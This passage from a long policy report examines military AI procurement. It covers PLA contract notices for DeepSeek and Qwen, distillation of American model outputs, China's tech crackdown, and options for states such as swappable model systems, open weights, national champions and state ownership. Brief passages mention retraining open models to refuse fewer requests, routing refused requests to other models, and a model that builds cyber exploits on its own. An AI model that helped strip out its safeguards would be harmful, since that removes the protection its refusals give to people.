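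Of those 338 suppliers, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report being owned by the state. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. But the state-owned companies won the larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the nontraditional vendors. Adding up the contracts with published values gives these shares:

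| Type of supplier | Known value of contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9m | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8m | 26% |
| Research institutions | $43.4m | 11% |

The biggest winners were mostly established Chinese defence suppliers. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for speech processing and translation. Private companies therefore do a good deal of the AI work in the PLA's published contract notices, but most of the money in those notices goes to the state sector.

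The study offers some evidence that military-civil fusion has increased competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they are recorded as bidding for, almost the same share as state-owned companies, which won 63 per cent. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so firms that did badly may be missing. McFaul and colleagues do not say that the policy caused private companies to win this work. China's civilian technology industry grew quickly over the same years and might have produced many of these suppliers without the policy.

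Some "nontraditional" suppliers also have ties to the state or to other companies. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, was founded by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and took large investments from two regional governments. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and then passed to owners including iFlytek executives.

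The contracts are small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices with prices, which total $535.5 million. By comparison, each of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million. The notices leave out classified purchases and a ceiling is not actual spending, so these figures don't show that China spends much less. In 2021 CSET judged that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the American military. The small sums fit a preference for cheap experiments. The Decoder reports that many of the procurement documents in a related study set short deadlines, which let the PLA test what is already available instead of waiting for a breakthrough.

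### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in the military

Newer notices name China's leading language models. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November. In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it asked for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for an "intelligent command information system". A document from May listed four model families that had to work on an internal military network without internet access: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models. In July the military specified DeepSeek for a training range where personnel practise hacking, and DeepSeek or Qwen for help with medical records.

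The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and procurement notices do not prove that anything was delivered. *Moolenaar*, a press release from the House Select Committee on China, quotes the committee's chairman as writing that DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems. He was arguing for stricter chip export controls, and the notices support the weaker claim that military units have been trying to integrate it.

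The notices also don't show that the state forced DeepSeek or Alibaba to help. A military unit can download an open-weight model and pay an ordinary contractor to install it, without telling the developer. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and had not paid or signed an agreement with any Chinese developer. The PLA can get the same models in the same way. This access depends on a company's decision to publish its models and has little to do with the government's legal powers.

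Downloading also frees the PLA from any limits the developer might want to enforce. If DeepSeek's licence prohibited a military use, the company could not detect a violation on an isolated network. Anthropic could not see how American forces used Claude either, but its contract still gave it grounds to object. But a developer that knows nothing about its military users can't help them when the model performs badly.

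Zhipu may have closer ties with the military. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what was discussed. The visitors may have received technical help, advance notice of new models, or only a sales presentation.

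Chinese military researchers have also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This technique, called distillation, produces a smaller model that imitates some of a larger one's abilities and needs much less computing power. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), the papers suggest that the researchers saw American models as a source of expertise and a way to catch up. The researchers would have had less reason to use American models if China's own companies had already supplied everything they needed. But papers and patents describe research, so they do not show how many of these systems reached military units.

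### 996.ICU and the limits on protest

The largest known protest by Chinese technology workers was about working hours. In March 2019 anonymous programmers created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, an American site for sharing software. The name was a joke that working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, would put people in intensive care. That schedule is 72 hours a week including breaks, while Chinese labour law limits the average week to 44 hours before overtime. Within weeks more than 200,000 users had bookmarked the page, and contributors listed companies they accused of imposing the schedule.

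Several Chinese web browsers, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, soon blocked the page. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, called the chance to work such hours a "huge blessing". The government did not delete the page, probably because GitHub was outside its direct control and too useful to Chinese programmers to block. In August 2021 China's supreme court and labour ministry published cases confirming that the 996 schedule was illegal. The protest had drawn attention to the problem, but the cases came more than two years later, when the government was already acting against large technology companies for other reasons.

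Organising against military work would be much more dangerous than organising against overtime. Workers who objected to overtime could appeal to a law that supported them, but engineers who objected to helping the PLA would be opposing national policy, and their employer could not safely grant their demand even if it agreed. The law allows only unions that belong to the party-led national federation, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982.

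There is no known public protest at a Chinese AI company comparable to the one over Project Maven. The lack of protest is weak evidence of what the engineers think. Google's managers learned from a letter how many employees objected and how strongly, whereas a Chinese manager may see only that someone has resigned or is working slowly. In Hirschman's terms, the state has largely closed off voice, and the travel rules now also restrict one kind of exit. Engineers can still change jobs inside China, and some may choose companies with no obvious military customers.

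The travel rules could also drive away people the industry would otherwise have kept. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. A researcher who knows success will bring travel restrictions has a reason to leave before becoming successful. The rules are too new for anyone to have measured this effect. A good test would compare where researchers who wrote leading Chinese AI papers worked before May 2026 with where they work a few years later.

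### What outsiders cannot see

The American military keeps much of its AI work secret, but journalists can sue to see contracts, legislators can question officials in public and a supplier can argue its case in court. China's national rules on open government information give journalists no workable way to obtain military contracts, and the country has no independent legislature or press to pursue them. Most of what is publicly known about PLA purchases comes from notices the military chose to publish.

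The data from these notices has large gaps. More than a quarter of the notices in the CSET study gave no price, and the study was missing a set from early 2023, which makes it hard to measure growth over the two full years. The count for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The PLA may have been buying more AI, or some of the rise may have come from it publishing more of its purchases or describing more of them as AI.

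Much of the analysis also comes from Americans with a stake in the subject. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China published their joint report to argue for restrictions on Chinese models, and put some of their evidence in a classified annex. The procurement records the report cites are probably genuine, but the committees selected them to show a threat. Nobody has published a comparable collection of procurement notices for systems that the PLA tried and then abandoned.

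Secrecy may also cause trouble inside the Chinese system. A company that cannot safely refuse an order has a reason to promise too much and hide disappointing results. This worry is only plausible, and there is some evidence against it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that Chinese defence experts discussed problems with data, networks and the reliability of AI quite openly in their journals. However, such general criticism is safer than telling a senior officer that a particular system does not work, and those private conversations leave no public record.

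### The action against Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Between 2020 and 2022, China acted against its largest technology companies more abruptly than the United States has against its own. Of the actions against Ant, Alibaba and Didi, only the one against Alibaba was clearly about competition, though people often call the whole campaign antitrust enforcement.

China's crackdown on its technology companies began with Ant, the payments company that Jack Ma founded. Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would then have been the largest share offering in history. Regulators stopped the offering on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to start and ten days after Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. They made Ant restructure, and in July 2023 they fined it 7.1 billion yuan, about $1 billion, mainly for breaking rules on finance and consumer protection.

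In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for preventing merchants on its shopping sites from also selling through rivals. The fine was 4 per cent of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021. Two days after trading began, the internet regulator announced a security review of the company, and it soon had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, the next month for violating data and security laws.

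Alibaba could easily afford its fine. The greater harm was probably that investors could no longer predict what the government would allow. An American company facing an antitrust case usually has years to argue before a judge orders anything, and can then appeal, while Ant lost its share offering overnight. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, a working paper by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, found that after China adopted new antitrust guidelines for online platforms in 2021, start-up creation and venture investment fell in the affected industries relative to others. This comparison is better evidence than a general fall in investment, which the pandemic, a property slump and American restrictions could also have caused.

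The finding seems to conflict with the history of the Bell System, where other companies invented more after antitrust action. But the American government made Bell's patents available to everyone and left its rivals alone. China's campaign threatened the rivals too, since any start-up that grew large might be the next target. It also made selling a start-up to a large company or listing it abroad less attractive.

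The damage to AI is harder to find. Alibaba developed Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open-weight models, within two years of its fine. Officials declared the campaign largely over in early 2023, and in February 2025 Xi met technology executives including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. The campaign may have kept some start-ups from forming or growing, but Alibaba still became one of China's leading AI companies.

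### Does more control produce better AI?

China's models are the best evidence that state control does not ruin innovation. The House Homeland Security Committee said that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier. America's standards institute, NIST, called the model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. Zhipu reached that level while on a US trade blacklist.

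The committees say much of China's apparent progress came from Chinese developers using networks of fraudulent accounts to copy the outputs of American models. That may explain part of it, but companies in many other countries could have copied the same outputs, and few have come so close to the frontier. Chinese developers must also have the engineers and computing power to use what they copied.

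These successes do not show that compulsion works, though. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that Liang had founded, and Alibaba and Moonshot are private companies that compete with each other for customers. According to the committees, the state has provided mostly financial support, through public investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which helps developers survive heavy losses. Government contracts can also help. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that Chinese facial recognition companies developed more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to more surveillance data. The evidence that the state gained by restricting companies is much weaker than the evidence that it gained by giving them what they needed.

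The restrictions have more visible drawbacks. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* that Chinese start-ups move to Singapore because they can raise foreign money more easily there. The Manus order showed investors that they might be unable to sell a company even after it had moved. China did block Meta's ownership of Manus, which said in August 2026 that it would soon be independent again. But Manus had no model of its own and ran on Western ones, so the government kept a team and a product without gaining a frontier model.

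Foreign sales could suffer next. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) says this would upend the strategy that gave Chinese companies a global following. Foreign developers adapt open models and find their faults, and the State Council itself has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If Beijing closed the best models, it would give up some of that influence for secrecy. The PLA could still get them, but it would need the developers' cooperation, so the state's legal powers would matter more than they do now.

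Foreign governments also react to the powers Beijing already has. The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskier parts of American infrastructure. The 2017 law makes it hard to believe a Chinese company that promises never to help China's intelligence services. Companies therefore lose some foreign customers even if the government never uses its power to compel them.

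### China and the United States compared

| Part of the ability to use AI | United States | China | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | Agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX; the Pentagon bars Claude | Can download leading Chinese models; researchers also copy American outputs | American lead in the models themselves |
| Terms of use | "Any lawful use" from most suppliers, after a public fight with one | No known public refusal; contract terms mostly unseen | Chinese military probably faces fewer supplier limits |
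| Integration into working systems | More than 100,000 Maven users; frontier models in wartime use | Many notices and trials; no reliable count of users | Too thin to rank |
| Continuity of supply | Months of rebuilding after the break with Anthropic | A supplier cannot withdraw a downloaded model; future ones need chips | Chinese advantage for models it already has |
| Trust between the parties | Open disputes, court cases and surveys | Travel bans suggest distrust; little free expression of opinion | Too thin to rank |

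The American advantage in access does not guarantee better military systems. A slightly weaker model connected to the right data can be more useful than a stronger one that officers can't use, as the slow rollout of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil showed.

China's advantage on terms and continuity comes largely from open weights rather than its political system, so any government with enough computing power could have much of it. China's supply of new models is less secure. The chairman of the House committee on China wrote in the committee's letter that the American chip designer NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. If Chinese developers need American chips or know-how to keep up, Washington can interrupt their progress, and Beijing cannot prevent this by giving orders to its own companies.

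Better data on integration could most easily change the comparison. Researchers would need to know how many PLA units use these models every week, how long approval takes and whether commanders rely on the results. The United States publishes rough figures on weekly use in its own military and scattered evidence on approval times. For China, even the number of purchased systems that reached a working unit is unknown.

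## Could a state avoid this dependence by owning or running its own models?

A state can protect itself against losing any one AI company, but no government is known to have a current frontier model entirely under its own control. The cheapest protection is to build systems in which one model can replace another. Running open-weight models on government machines offers more protection, because nobody can withdraw them, but in December 2026 the best of these were three to six months behind the best commercial models. Favouring a national company or becoming an owner gives a government more influence over the developer, but it still needs scarce engineers and, in most countries, American chips.

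### Systems built so that models can be swapped

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state needs to own the system around a model more than it needs to own the model. They define "decision sovereignty" as control over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

- policy: which outputs may inform which actions
- routing: which model or human reviewer gets each task
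- versions: when to upgrade, freeze or go back to an earlier model
- constraints: what the system refuses, and when it refers a case upwards
- audit: the records of what the model produced and what people did with it
- action: who gives final approval, above all for the use of force

In this design, commercial models produce only analysis, such as summaries or lists of options, in a common format. State-owned software chooses the model, checks its output against the state's own rules and sends it to human reviewers. Only an authorised person can turn the result into an order. The software logs each step so that staff can trace a mistake or return to an earlier version. The military also needs a plan for working with a weaker model, or with none.

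Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. In February 2026, a mission that relied on Claude could have continued without it only with months of rebuilding. The Pentagon's order for modular systems was only a month old, and open interfaces would not have removed the need for retesting.

The paper gives no costs and reports no trial. It also promotes a proprietary method, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose workings are kept secret. The main expense would probably be keeping a second model ready, which means paying for access, testing every important workflow on it and repeating the tests after each update. A common format may also leave out abilities that only one model has.

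A state-owned layer can add restrictions to a model, but it cannot remove refusals that the supplier trained into the model. It can only send the refused request to another model, which may also refuse. This makes control over constraints the hardest of the six to get from a commercial supplier.

Swapping models reduces the effect of a protest at one company, but the state would still be vulnerable to a joint refusal of the kind that Google and OpenAI employees asked for in 2026. The state's own logs would help investigators find out what a model contributed to a disaster, but they would contain no information about models the companies haven't released. Market power could also move from the model's developer to whoever runs the connecting software. Wei and Shu want the state to own that software, but Palantir owns it in the Maven Smart System.

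### Open-weight models on government machines

Any government can run an open-weight model on its own closed network, as Chinese military units have sought to do with DeepSeek and Qwen. Its engineers can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) calls open weights a "counterintuitive instrument of sovereign control".

Grogan also claims that open models have reached frontier performance, but newer measurements show a gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on an index that combines several tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

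A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models are improving. The evaluator METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over six months it would double about 1.7 times (6 ÷ 3.6), growing by a factor of about 3.2. If the best closed model could complete 16-hour tasks half the time, a six-month lag would therefore put Ergo at tasks of about five hours.

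| Estimate of the lag | Months | Doublings | Closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best Chinese model | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Raschka, best American model | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 | 2.2–2.8 | 4.7–6.9 |

The calculation assumes that a model three months behind on Raschka's index is also three months behind in task length, which may not be true. It also assumes that closed models improved steadily throughout the lag, and that military work resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly about software.

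Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids the first assumption by fitting the lag directly to METR's task data. It found a lag of 4.4 months, close to the four-month average Epoch AI calculated from its own index. But Mozilla put the difference in task length at a factor of only 1.74, because it used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. The doubling time therefore matters about as much as the choice between a three-month and a four-month lag, and probably more.

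METR's doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put the factor for a six-month lag between 2.9 and 3.6. The task lengths were much less certain, but an error that inflated every model's figure by the same proportion would not affect the ratio between two models.

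The lag could be larger than public test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot obtain and train on. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. This matters to a government because a favoured customer can sometimes get such a model early, as the National Security Agency apparently did with Mythos.

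The performance gap is also wider on some tasks than on average. In a test that Mozilla cites, models had to find several facts hidden in a text of about a million tokens, or word fragments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. An intelligence analyst searching thousands of reports would notice that difference, but a clerk drafting travel forms probably would not.

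The Pentagon would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, so the six-month lag applies to it. By the same arithmetic, choosing Ergo means forgoing Kimi, which can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. Other governments may accept Chinese models more readily, or test them for hidden behaviour and take the risk.

Running a model costs more than downloading its weights. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a developer sets in training. At one byte each, they fill about 1.1 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds. Even one copy therefore needs a server with several chips, and an army needs many copies. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported by Mozilla, 27 per cent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge in using open models, and 24 per cent named maintenance. Developers also got open models into production 12 percentage points less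 often than closed ones, a gap that Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

The state also needs somebody to keep publishing new models. Amazon could stop, and the Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. If closed models kept doubling every 3.6 months, a government that used the same model for a year would fall behind by another factor of ten.

Open weights give employees the least influence of the four approaches, because employees can oppose a release but cannot stop a particular use afterwards. The military can keep its use secret even from the developer, and the developer cannot raise the price of a model the state already has. But the state remains exposed to the market power of chipmakers and, if it rents its servers, of cloud companies.

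### A favoured national company

France has chosen to support a domestic company, the Paris start-up Mistral. The French military has preferred Mistral's language models to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other public bodies use Mistral's models and services. Mistral said it would fine-tune models on defence data and run them on France's own infrastructure, according to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026).

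The agreement lasts three years, and its value is secret. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* puts the ministry's 2024 AI budget at €130 million, which the ministry planned to double over several years. The ministry also has Asgard, a classified supercomputer for AI. In June 2026 the French government announced another €655 million of investment in AI. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls that sum derisory beside American spending. Mistral raised €3 billion that September, well under half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

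France still depends on American technology. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its first large data centre, and that Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's computing capacity in a deal worth billions of dollars. But Mistral can decide where its models run and who gets the computing power, which it could not do if it rented everything from American cloud companies.

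Mistral offers its military customers the terms of use that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" and that the company's responsibility is to choose whom it works with. Defence brings in only 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, so it could afford to drop a military customer. If it dropped France, the country would keep any models already on its own machines but would need another source of new ones.

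A favoured company can also gain influence over what the state buys from others. Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, because this would create a dependence that was nearly impossible to reverse. He said Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. The danger of dependence is real, but Mistral was developing its own cybersecurity product. If Mensch is wrong about Mistral's models, following his advice would leave the army with flaws that an enemy using a stronger model could exploit. The army could test his claim by having Mythos and Mistral's models search the same non-secret code.

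Favouring a national company can also put off allies. France sought European money for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. The bid included about ten manufacturers from several countries, but La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the bid failed because Arcadia seemed too French.

The United Arab Emirates has a much closer relationship with its champion, G42. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is hard to imagine there, because Sheikh Tahnoon would represent both the company and the state.

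G42's weak point is its supply of chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42's data centres were full of Chinese equipment until two years ago, and that in July 2026 the American government allowed it to buy the most advanced chips without a separate licence for each delivery. G42 plans a site for 2.5 million AI processors, but a later administration could withdraw the permission. The Next Web argues that American ownership would make G42's access more secure, because it would not need renewing, but the Emirates would then have given up part of their national champion to keep it supplied with chips.

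Such arrangements can also damage public trust. Democrats in Congress have asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon that bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, rejected the suggestion that the two were connected and said the United States wants to export AI chips regardless.

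A national company's employees can still protest, and their protest is more serious if the state has no second domestic supplier. The state also has less reason to enforce antitrust law against a company it has chosen to rely on. The state and the company may keep fewer secrets from each other if officials sit on the board, but the public learns no more. The price of France's agreement, for example, has not been disclosed.

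### State ownership and state laboratories

The United States has recently bought stakes in companies it considers strategic, though most of them are not AI developers. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel was already due to receive. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company would give it a share of the profits but little say over the company's usage policy.

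Special rights can give a government more control than ordinary shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block its sale or a decision to stop supplying the military. Such a right might cost the government nothing up front, but investors would pay less for a company whose decisions a president could overrule. Ownership also gives the government a financial reason to treat a company leniently in an antitrust case.

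America's national laboratories have supercomputers, secret data and staff with clearances, but they mostly use frontier models built by outside developers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November to connect the laboratories' computers and data for AI research. Within a month the Energy Department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Owning the computer protects the state's data and helps it avoid interruptions, but the companies still decide what to train next.

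Public bodies elsewhere have trained their own models. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, then among the strongest open models, but trained it on Amazon's cloud. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla's report notes, released the training data and code along with the weights. Apertus has up to 70 billion parameters, about one-sixteenth as many as Ergo. It is useful for research and for public services that need to know what went into a model, but it was not meant to match frontier models.

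Some Americans have called for a much larger state effort. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The government would have funded private companies through long contracts rather than nationalising them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that the leading laboratories would eventually merge into a government project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in 2025 that an American crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage.

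Taking over an existing company would be expensive and legally difficult. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Grogan gives Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 as $380 billion, more than a quarter of the Pentagon's requested annual budget, and investors have valued it far higher since. The government would then also have to fund each new model, unless it sold chatbot services commercially.

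A state monopoly would also remove the competition that lets the Pentagon compare models and replace a bad one, and the state could keep far more secret. Grogan expects classified AI to diverge from commercial AI until the public can neither see nor measure what the classified systems do. Officials would know about new models before release, which they cannot count on today, but few outsiders could check those models.

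Nationalisation would not bind the engineers to their jobs either. Federal employees may not strike, but they can resign. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. Seventy of the project's scientists signed a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. The army classified the petition, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. A government AI laboratory could suppress a petition in the same way, but its researchers would have offers from private companies at home or abroad. The state would find it much harder to replace them than to replace a contract.
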